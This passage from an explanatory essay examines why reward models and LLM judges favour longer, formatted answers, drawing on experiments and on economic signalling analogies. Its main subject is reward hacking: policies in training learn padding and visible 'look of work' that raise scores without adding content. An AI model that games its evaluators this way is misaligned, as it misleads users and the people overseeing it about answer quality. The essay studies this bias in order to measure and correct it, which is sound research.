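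This complicates the correction, because raising the scores of long answers may be right for mathematics but wrong elsewhere. When Fein and colleagues applied the direction they found in mathematics to RewardBench 2, the correlation for the Allen Institute's model rose from 0.37 to 0.44. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts. As scored by a judge that adjusts for length, the new direction improved the answers chosen by four of the reward models but worsened those chosen by the Allen Institute's.

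Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether models prefer wordier answers when neither answer is wrong. A language model rewrote each answer to make it wordier, then rewrote that version to undo the change, so that both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. The researchers gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, and to three commercial language models acting as judges. The models preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time. In a similar test of formatting, they preferred a list to prose almost 90% of the time.

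People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, which also included flattery, having more of the feature correlated at 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The human figures come from only 100 pairs per feature, but they still show why a reward model's preference is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have chosen.

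*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looks for bias another way, by splitting the original RewardBench benchmark according to whether the better answer is the longer one. FsfairX, a widely used reward model from 2024, picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. A much larger model with 70 billion parameters was nearly even, at 97% and 96%, as was a small one called GRM, at 90% and 89%.

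All of these models did worse on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The largest model chose the better answer in 52% of these pairs, compared with 93% when the better answer had the more elaborate style. GRM and FsfairX scored slightly lower in both cases.

Shinoda and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used direct preference optimisation to train policies to favour the best ones. Answers from a Llama policy became 11 to 20% longer, depending on the reward model, and those from a Gemma policy 18 to 28% longer. Answers grew longer even with GRM and the largest reward model, which had seemed almost unbiased on RewardBench. The policies also did much better with a judge that adjusts for length, so some of the added text may have been useful. But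 little sign of bias on a fixed benchmark does not guarantee that answers will stay the same length, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recommend also measuring the answers that a reward model selects or trains a policy to write.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Formatting is another kind of visible effort, and a language model can add it without writing anything new. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first counted how often formatting appeared in winning and losing answers. They took people's preferences from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and GPT-4's preferences from about 170,000 of its verdicts on AlpacaEval.

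Such counts can mislead, because better language models may also happen to use more bold text. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a controlled test. They removed a feature from answers that contained it, left everything else unchanged, and had evaluators compare the two versions. An evaluator with no preference for the feature would choose the formatted version half the time. The test used 200 pairs for each feature, and the evaluators were GPT-4 Turbo and six openly available models that score or compare answers.

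| Feature | People: share of winning and losing answers with it | GPT-4: share of winning and losing answers with it | GPT-4 Turbo: how often the formatted version wins | Six open models: lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% and 4.5% | 42.8% and 16.8% | 90% | 38% and 99% |
| Lists | 38.8% and 31.7% | 61.7% and 50.0% | 76% | 50% and 94% |
| Emojis | 0.7% and 0.6% | 2.0% and 1.4% | 87% | 15% and 97% |
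| Links | 1.2% and 1.1% | 1.6% and 1.3% | 87% | 27% and 85% |

The answers people preferred had bold text and lists more often than those they rejected, but emojis and links made little difference. GPT-4 favoured all four. The answers it preferred were 36% longer than those it rejected, compared with 20% for people. The evidence about people is weaker because the controlled test did not include them.

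GPT-4's preference may also depend on what it is asked to judge. In UltraFeedback, another dataset, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and these ratings determined the winner. Winning answers were only 13% longer than losing ones, and bold text was almost as common in the losing answers as in the winning ones.

The open models differed in which formatting they favoured. FsfairX chose the version with bold text 96% of the time but the version with emojis only 15% of the time, while a model from Skywork chose both almost always. OffsetBias, one of the six, was a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several other biases. It chose bold text less often than FsfairX did, but lists more often (84% of the time, up from 69%). If the models were all detecting a real benefit of formatting, their choices should be more alike.

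More recent votes suggest that people still like formatted answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a ranking of language models based on people's votes, adjusts its main ratings for length, headers, lists and bold text because voters favour them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes on answers from 116 models. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. The effects of formatting, length and language overlapped substantially, so in a study that measures length alone, some of the effect attributed to length may come from formatting.

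A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on comparisons without any answers containing bold text or lists. It chose the bold version of an answer 57.5% of the time and the list version 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer always won. When these pairs made up just 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold text rose to 88%, and in a separate run the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. This agrees with Singhal and colleagues' finding that a few easy training pairs can have a large influence if the reward model learns little from the rest.

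The policies trained against these reward models picked up the formatting too. Zhang and colleagues compared training on a single batch of scored answers with training in rounds, in which the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores those as well. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single batch with 60,000, and further rounds increased it. In each new round, the policy can add more of whatever earned points in the previous one. How much formatting a policy ends up using therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward model's preference.

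Deleting formatted answers from the data removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. It worked better to train two scores side by side, one meant to follow the amount of formatting and the other meant to ignore it. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method worked well only once training skipped the step that separates the two scores for batches with no bold text, since those batches contain no information about it.

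### Deployed models

Experiments on reward models don't measure the wordiness of the assistants people use. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models available at the end of 2025 on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some asked for a fact or a single line of code, and others were too vague to answer without asking what the user meant. The researchers wrote the shortest adequate reply to each prompt and counted how many more characters each model used.

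GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023 and one of the oldest models, was the least wordy, typically using 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 ranked ninth with 87, and the wordiest models used many times more than the most concise. Results also varied with the type of prompt. GPT-5 was the most concise on factual questions, with fewer than nine extra characters, but was not among the ten most concise overall.

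Newer models tended to be wordier, but only slightly. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten. The measure of excess length is strict. If the question is which planet is the largest, anything beyond "Jupiter" counts as excess, including the other words in a full-sentence answer.

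Borisov and colleagues measured only what the finished models wrote, so their results can't show how much of the excess came from a reward model. A model may also have learned to explain itself from the human-written answers it imitated before RLHF, and some developers may want it to.

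## What evaluators read in length: information or the look of work

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more facts, or enough working for the reader to catch an error. But it may also just look as though more work went into it. If evaluators respond to what the extra text contains, a reward model that ignored length would lose some of what users value. But padding can raise an answer's score as much as useful content does if evaluators respond to the look of work.

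### What the extra text contains

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, start from the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. They assume that the judge's view of an answer's quality has two parts:

$$\text{quality} \;\propto\; \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length, though repeating a sentence adds nothing to it. Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much variety the answer contains beyond what the prompt would lead one to expect.

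They tested each part separately on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so an answer of the usual quality would win half the time.

The first experiment varied desirability and kept entropy roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical and offensive answers all won much less than half the time, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. Two of the variants also test length. One repeated the ordinary answer three times and won less than half the time. The other was full of broad, unrelated details and did much worse than an ordinary answer. GPT-4 evidently doesn't reward just any added text. However, these are crude kinds of padding, and an answer pasted three times looks like a malfunction. A policy trained against a reward model would probably learn something subtler.

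In the second experiment, GPT-4 was prompted for concise or detailed answers, with no mention of desirability. Twenty-five people who work with language models judged the results.

| Type of answer | Wins against ordinary answers: people | Wins against ordinary answers: GPT-4 | Wins against answers of similar length: people | Wins against answers of similar length: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
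| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so the preference for detail is not unique to language models. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate for the concise answers was 35%, more than three times their win rate with human judges. If people were judging well, the adjustment discounted a good deal of real quality along with the bias.

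To compare answers of similar length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new reference answers in five length ranges, each 200 words wide, and matched each answer with a reference from its own range. When people judged the answers, this matching cut the gap between concise and detailed answers from 51 percentage points to 26. Length might explain some of the remaining gap too, because two answers in the same range can still differ by nearly 200 words.

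GPT-4 also compared these new references with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. References averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, those averaging 541 words won 63%, and those averaging 708 words won 71%. At 913 words, the win rate fell to 67%, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long answers can become inconsistent. That may be right, but they didn't measure desirability separately, so it could explain almost any drop in the win rate.

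A more serious difficulty is that entropy does not distinguish useful information from padding. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues explain that the excessive length raised the answer's information mass and inflated its perceived quality. If so, information mass includes some padding as well as real information.

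They also gave the concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. In nine, the score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed, as one would expect if each further detail were worth less than the last. But the answers differed in content as well as length, so these scores don't establish a length bias.

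Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which made its answers about 40% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points against the usual reference answers and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against reference answers of similar length, so between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained when length was matched.

### Long hours as an audition

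Barlevy and Neal make a comparable argument about lawyers' long hours. In their model, neither a new associate nor the firm knows whether the associate has the talent to be a partner. The firm finds out by looking at the associate's work, and it learns more when it has more work to judge.

Suppose an ordinary associate produces 1 unit of output per task and a talented one produces 1.2, but luck raises or lowers each associate's total by up to 5 units, with every amount in that range equally likely. Over 10 tasks, ordinary associates produce between 5 and 15 units and talented ones between 7 and 17. A total between 7 and 15 is equally likely from either type, so the firm learns nothing from it. Only a total outside that overlap reveals the associate's type, and the chance of getting one is 20%. Over 20 tasks, the ranges are 15 to 25 and 19 to 29, and the chance rises to 40%.

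This information is valuable because a talented lawyer produces more as a partner, while an untalented partner would be a disaster for the firm. The best workload for a new associate therefore satisfies

$$\text{burden of the last task} = \text{what it produces} + \text{value of what it reveals}$$

In the model, it is efficient for associates to work longer than their current output alone would justify. The model does not require the single-crossing condition, because every task is equally burdensome for everyone and nobody has private knowledge to signal.

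Once an associate's prospects are settled, the extra hours no longer reveal anything useful, so they should stop. Barlevy and Neal looked for this drop in hours in surveys of lawyers who were associates at private firms in 2002 or early 2003 and answered again in 2012.

| Position in 2012 | Weekly hours in 2002–03 | Weekly hours in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity partner | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Non-equity partner | 51.8 | 54.3 |
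| Associate | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Counsel | 49.7 | 46.2 |
| Self-employed or outside private law firms | 49.9 | 47.0 |

Counsel are experienced lawyers in senior jobs that seldom lead to partnership, and non-equity partners are often still hoping for full partnership. Lawyers who had left the partnership track cut their working week by 3.7 hours more than those who were still on it or already partners. Falling pay does not explain the reduction, because annual earnings rose by about 45% both for lawyers who had left private firms and for those who were still associates, although the associates now worked about five hours more each week.

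A larger set of surveys, covering lawyers with 8 to 12 years' experience, shows a similar pattern. Counsel billed 24% fewer hours than associates and charged 17% more per hour. The gap was similar among men alone, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from mothers choosing shorter hours. But the surveys can't show whether lawyers cut their hours because they had lost their chance of partnership or left the partnership track because they wanted shorter hours. Barlevy and Neal call the results only suggestive, partly because many lawyers did not respond and the data don't record how many hours lawyers were working when they changed jobs.

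If associates were in a rat race, working long hours only to show that they found effort easy, they should cut their hours once promoted. Barlevy and Neal's best evidence against pure signalling is that lawyers who became partners hardly did so. However, new partners also take on management and the search for clients, which makes their time more valuable and could offset such a drop.

Associates' complaints about their hours fit either account. Those who say they would take lower pay for a lighter workload may be assuming that their chances of promotion would stay the same. If the long hours are an audition, that trade isn't available, because the firm would learn less about them from a lighter workload.

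The comparison with length is useful mainly because the firm judges what associates produce, and long hours help only by giving it more to judge. A longer answer can likewise give an evaluator who checks it more claims to test and more chances to find a mistake. But seeing more work should raise estimates of good workers and lower those of bad ones. If half of all associates are talented, a firm that draws sound conclusions will still think, on average, that half of them are, however much work it sees. An evaluator that raises its estimate of everyone who works longer is not drawing sound conclusions from the extra work.

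### Effort as a stand-in for quality

Such an evaluator might be using what psychologists call the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge something to be better because they think more work went into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) tested this in *The effort heuristic* by changing what people believed about how an object was made while keeping the object the same.

In one experiment, people rated a poem higher, and thought it worth more money, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. In another, people compared two abstract paintings. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Those who considered themselves art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

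The experiment most relevant to length bias used pictures of medieval arms and armour. People rated a piece higher if they thought it had taken a blacksmith 110 hours rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. They seem to have relied more on effort when quality was harder to see. Singhal and colleagues' reward models behaved similarly, favouring length most on the dataset where they had learned least about quality.

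In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings. The result for the paintings held up, but the one for the poem did not, and a revised attempt with new participants had mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so the finding about blurred pictures rests on the original study.

People don't always take effort as a good sign. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded some people of the idea that good art takes effort and others of the idea that it takes talent. Whether people inferred quality from effort depended on which idea they had in mind. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, An Zhang, Yiwen Zhang and colleagues studied everyday rather than professional drawings and report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against the work.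 If evaluators read length as a sign of effort, a long reply may look thorough when the question is hard but suggest that the writer was struggling when it is easy.

People in these experiments were told about the effort, but services can also display it. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. When a site showed the work it was supposedly doing, people sometimes preferred waiting for results to getting identical ones immediately. A language model that displays its steps might benefit in the same way, even if the steps don't improve the answer.

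Making work visible can also improve it. Buell, Kim and Tsay studied food service in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*. In the working-paper version of their results, when customers and staff could see each other, customers perceived more effort and rated quality 17.3% higher, but service time also fell by 13.2%. Asking a language model to show its steps could similarly change the answer itself as well as how it looks.

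People can also appear to work long hours without doing so. Suppose a consulting firm expects its staff to be always available, and some consultants quietly arrange lighter schedules while letting others assume they work as much as everyone else. If their performance reviews were as good as those of colleagues who did work very long hours, while people who openly asked for lighter schedules fared worse, the firm would be rewarding the appearance of long hours. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that long hours are useful mainly because they give the firm more work to judge.

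### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations from a language model help people tell when it is right. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

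For each question, the researchers kept the model's answer the same and prepared explanations of three lengths. The shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was, typically in 9 words. The middle version added a brief reason and was typically 24 to 34 words long, depending on the model, while the longest was 64 to 115. They also varied the stated certainty independently of length, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

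People were more confident in an answer with a brief reason than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. To test whether this confidence was justified, the researchers calculated how often people gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 57% with the shortest explanations and 54% with the longest. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the added text helped.

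In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one between 75% and 78% of the time. People who read the explanations did so about 59% or 60% of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about reliability that was available in the models' probabilities.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an audition, the extra material should have improved their judgment without raising their average confidence. Length could not have been a sign of correctness within the experiment, because each answer appeared with explanations of every length. People may have learned to treat it as one elsewhere, if they were used to longer explanations coming from people who knew more.

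Most participants could not check the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The result may therefore not apply to experts, or to questions that readers can easily check. The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so some of the added confidence may have come from arguments that people found persuasive but couldn't evaluate.

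### One question answered three ways

Suppose someone asks whether 1,001 is a prime number, and a judge sees one of these answers:

- **Short and right:** No.
- **Long, with a useful check:** No. It equals 7 × 143, and 143 equals 11 × 13. You can confirm this by multiplying back, since 7 × 11 is 77 and 77 × 13 is 1,001.
- **Long, with padding:** No. Prime numbers have fascinated mathematicians since antiquity and matter in many fields. Deciding whether a number is prime takes care, and 1,001 is a good example of why.

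All three are correct, and the two long ones are about the same length. A judge that looks only for information would score them differently from one that looks only for signs of work, but the size of the difference depends on whether the judge can do the multiplication.

| What the judge responds to | Judge who can check the working | Judge who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The useful check scores highest; padding scores no better than the short answer | Both long answers gain as much as length is usually worth |
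| The look of work | Both long answers gain, though perhaps less than with a judge who can't check | Both long answers gain, whether or not length is usually worth anything |

The right-hand column shows why this is hard to settle by watching judges who can't check the answers. Suppose 70% of the long answers such a judge has seen were right, compared with 50% of the short ones. The judge can then reasonably be more confident in a long answer, even though the padding in this case is no evidence that it's right. A judge who simply admires effort may give the same scores. To tell the two judges apart, one would have to know how often long answers have been right, or change that frequency and see whether the judge's scores change too.

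Wrong answers better show which kind of judge is scoring. Suppose the question is whether 1,001 is prime and the answer is "Yes". On its own, that answer gives the judge no reasoning to check. If it adds that 1,001 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, a judge who tries the division will find that 7 does divide it, and should score the longer answer below the bare one. A judge impressed by the look of work would score it higher. Tests that use only correct answers miss this difference, because both kinds of judge may give a correct answer a higher score when it includes a sound check.

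### Tests that would separate the explanations

A good test would vary length while keeping the content fixed. Hu and colleagues did this by repeating an answer three times, but nobody normally pads an answer that way. Their concise and detailed answers are more natural but differ in content. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer by using rewritten answers, and the models' preference for the wordier versions suggests that the look of an answer affects their choices. But even a careful rewrite can make an explanation clearer, so people would need to confirm that the longer version added nothing useful.

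The test would also compare judges who can check the answers with judges who can't. It would be better to teach the same people how to check than to compare experts with novices, who may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about effort. Giving judges the correct answer in advance would be simpler, but someone who already knows that 1,001 is not prime learns nothing about correctness from the multiplication and can value it only as an explanation for other readers.

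Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics. The one that couldn't judge the mathematics favoured long solutions, and the four that could penalised them. This fits the idea that length stands in for quality when an evaluator can't assess it, but the comparison is rough because the models also differed in age and training data. Being able to check an answer also did not make the four models indifferent to its length. They could score a correct solution below a wrong one because the correct one was wordy, which an evaluator looking only for information would have had no reason to do.

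## Whether length costs the model anything, and whether the evaluator adjusts

An evaluator who can't check an answer could still learn something from its length if good answers were easier to lengthen than bad ones. Long hours are informative about a junior lawyer because people who don't mind them are more willing to work them. It is hard to find a similar reason why good answers would be easier for a language model to lengthen.

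### The price of another paragraph

A policy in training doesn't get tired, and the usual training objective doesn't penalize it for using more tokens. The developer pays for the computing and the reader spends time reading, but the score doesn't account for either.

It is also unclear who the two types would be, since training usually involves one policy, not a population of workers. The closest equivalents to high and low types are questions the policy can answer correctly and questions it can't. The hidden difference between them is real, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of their explanations could. But for length to reveal this difference, another paragraph would have to cost the policy less on the questions it can answer.

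The two-type example of the rat race shows what happens otherwise. As before, someone who works *h* hours is worth *h* + *v* to a firm, where *v* is 1 for the high type and 0 for the low type. This time, the hours cost both types *h*²/4, which was previously the high type's cost alone. If firms could see the types, everyone would work 2 hours, and low types would net 1 and high types 2. If firms can't see them, high types have to work long enough that low types gain nothing by copying them:

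$$h + 1 - \frac{h^2}{4} \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h \ge 4$$

At 4 hours, a high type earns 5 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 1. A low type gets the same net gain by working 2 hours and admitting to being a low type. The extra hours therefore cancel the whole benefit of being recognised as a high type, and if the requirement were any higher, high types would do better to pass for low types. If everyone instead works 2 hours and firms pay the average value, each person nets 1 plus the share of high types. Everyone is then better off than under separation, but firms can't infer anyone's type from their hours.

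People may still work too long. If half of them are high types and firms treat anyone who works less than 3 hours as a low type, everyone will work 3 hours and net 1.25, because anyone who cut back to 2 hours would net only 1. They would all net 1.5 if the firms asked for 2 hours. Competition between firms should end this waste, but a policy can't be moved away from a reward model that gives high scores only to long answers by the same process.

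Spence adds that a signal can work for one kind of job and fail for another, because one ability may make the signal easier to produce while others do not. A long answer may well be easier for a more fluent policy to produce. Length would then signal fluency, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

### Where a difference in cost might come from

The KL penalty lowers the reward for some long answers, but only because the starting model would have been unlikely to write them, not because they are wrong.

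At the optimum Lambert derives, a bonus for length multiplies the odds of a long answer by the same factor on every question. Suppose the policy can answer half of the questions, and the starting model writes a long answer to 60% of those and to 40% of the others. Length is then a useful clue to whether the policy can answer a question. The table shows how useful it remains when the reward model adds half a point to long answers.

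| | Long answers when the policy knows | Long answers when it doesn't | Chance that a long answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 55% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 50% |

A stronger penalty slows the loss of information, but only by keeping the policy closer to where it started.

Developers can also subtract points for each token. The penalty per token is the same for right and wrong answers, as when both types of worker lose *h*²/4 from working *h* hours. A developer could penalize correct answers less, but would first have to know which ones were correct, and would then have no need to infer correctness from length.

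A more promising possibility is that long answers expose a weak policy's mistakes. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points for each extra sentence and subtracts 1 point for each error it detects. Suppose also that 2% of the extra sentences contain an error on questions the policy can answer, and 20% do on questions it can't. If the reward model detects every error, an extra sentence raises the score by 0.08 points on average when the policy can answer the question and lowers it by 0.1 when it can't. This meets the single-crossing condition, so a long answer would be a sign that the policy can answer the question.

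But if the reward model catches only 40% of the errors, another sentence gains 0.092 points in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so writing more raises the score in both. In this example, the reward model has to catch more than half of the errors before length can separate the two cases. Length is less useful to a reward model that good. One like DeBERTa, which couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones in Fein and colleagues' test, would hardly penalize the errors in extra sentences. A policy can also add sentences that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as a remark that prime numbers have long fascinated mathematicians.

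### When job applications became cheap to write

A similar loss of information has happened in a real labour market. On Freelancer.com, employers hire people for short online jobs, and applicants name a price and write a brief proposal. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that writes the proposal with a click, and employers could not see who had used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) compared proposals for small coding jobs before and after language models came into wide use. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to evidence that the applicant had engaged with the particular job. They also measured how long applicants took to apply after opening the job post.

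Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants spent an average of less than a minute and a half on each proposal, but the same person tended to score higher on proposals that took longer. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to favor higher scores, since the people they hired who scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

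Employers seem to have paid only for some kinds of effort. Good grammar, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills also took time, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers would pay more for them. An applicant can paste the same polished paragraph into every application, so only the parts written for a particular job show that the applicant spent time on it.

The comparison period was mostly after March 2024. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 155 words and a score of 11.9, compared with 89 words and 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Across all proposals, the value of a score one standard deviation higher fell from $26 to $15, and scores no longer predicted good work. The time applicants spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but the proposal no longer showed how much time they had spent. Among proposals written with the tool, those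 that took longer scored lower.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the $26 and $15 figures cover only applications that employers appear to have considered, judging by what they clicked on and scrolled past. The difference between the figures is therefore unlikely to be due to employers no longer reading applications. It is also unlikely to be due to proposals becoming alike, since their scores varied more than before.

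To estimate the effect of losing only this signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed written proposals from it. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model, which assumes that more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. The data from before ChatGPT are consistent with that assumption but don't test it directly. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest.

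In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured how well the key words in each letter matched those in the job post. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially among workers who had previously written the most generic ones. Before the launch, employers were more likely to start a private conversation with applicants who had tailored their letters. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

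The drop was 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used other language models, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. Still, employers who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart have reason to discount both, which is unfair to the people who did the work themselves. Employers also began to rely more on applicants' records on the site, and the link between reputation and getting a conversation grew 22% stronger.

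Unlike the earlier applicants, a language model has always been able to produce long text easily. The people who judge its answers may be more like the employers. They learned to read when a long, specific piece of writing usually meant that someone had spent time on it, and some of their preference for length may be left over from that time.

### An evaluator who expects the effort

The employers adjusted quickly. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and conversations weakened within a month of the tool's launch. The decline was 51% among employers who had hired someone in the previous three months and 28% among the rest. Few employers on the site hire often enough to learn much from their mistakes, so many must have noticed that more letters were polished or heard about language models elsewhere.

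An evaluator who adjusts for extra effort may still induce people to make it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) describes a manager whose output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers pay in advance, based on past output, so working harder now raises later pay by making the manager look more talented. But employers can work out how much effort the manager would choose, and they subtract it from output before judging talent.

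Suppose the average manager has a talent of 10 and one more year of pay to come, and that employers move their estimate of talent halfway towards whatever the latest output implies. Effort of *a* costs the manager *a*²/8. Each unit of effort raises next year's pay by 0.5, so the manager stops at 2 units, where the marginal cost of effort is also 0.5. Average output is then 12. Employers subtract the 2 units of effort they expected and correctly conclude that average talent is 10. If the manager made no effort, output would average 10, but employers would still subtract 2, infer a talent of 8, and lower their estimate to 9. The manager would lose 1 in pay to save effort worth 0.5.

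This is signal jamming, which, unlike the rat race, doesn't require the single-crossing condition, because nobody has private knowledge to reveal. It can therefore occur even if adding length is no harder on one question than on another. The difficulty is with the evaluator, because the usual reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. When Singhal and colleagues' policy for WebGPT more than doubled the length of its answers, the reward model couldn't adjust. Employers who also failed to adjust would see the average output of 12, raise their estimate to 11, and overpay the average manager by 1.

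The incentive to make extra effort remains even when the evaluator expects it, though. Holmström's employers judge managers' ability correctly on average, but managers still work harder because more output would raise the employers' estimate of their ability, and with it their pay. A developer could work out how many points the average answer gains from its length and subtract them from every score. The scores would be less inflated, but the differences between them would be the same, so the policy would still gain by writing more. To change what the policy writes, the developer has to make the reward model give less credit for each added word.

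Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers can adjust the bonus for length. When two answers are equally good, a half-point bonus corresponds to the longer one winning 62% of the time. The new data will contain many more padded answers than the old. If labellers give no credit for padding and the longer answer wins only half of these comparisons, the fitted bonus falls to zero. If it wins 45% of them, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.2 points. The policy would then write shorter answers, and the remaining long ones might again deserve some extra credit. One round of retraining may therefore not be enough.

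Retraining is only as good as the labellers' judgments, and labellers rarely find out whether an answer was right, whereas an employer at least sees the finished job. But many employers on Freelancer.com adjusted despite having little hiring experience, so labellers might also adjust once every answer they see is long.

In Holmström's model, a manager's incentive to impress fades over the years unless their talent keeps changing, because a long record leaves employers less to learn from the latest output. Most reward models score each answer without any record of the policy's earlier ones, so padding raises the score of the thousandth answer as much as the first.

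The manager's effort is also productive. Barlevy and Neal point out that effort in such models need not be excessive, and in the example it is too low, since another unit would cost 0.5 and produce 1. Padding produces nothing, so any amount is too much. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

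### Padding without intent

Managers in this model act deliberately. A policy may not be a strategic agent, but like Spence's applicants, it doesn't need to be one, because training can make padding more common without intent.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how, using an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can measure from the answer itself, such as length, one step of training changes the average by

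$$\text{change in the average trait} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer and *ω* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. For example, suppose a policy writes 100 tokens half the time and 200 tokens the other half. If a training step makes each long answer 10% more likely and each short one 10% less likely, the average rises from 150 tokens to 155.

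The equation holds even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. Soubki and colleagues simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each and rewarded only quality, but a trait correlated with quality also spread, an effect they call hitchhiking. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on correctness, and the equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions came to influence the model's answers.

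They didn't study length, but the same reasoning applies to it. If better answers tend to be longer, training against a reward model with no length bias can still make a policy's answers longer. So longer answers after training are weak evidence of a biased reward model unless someone has also measured how the reward model scores length with quality held fixed.

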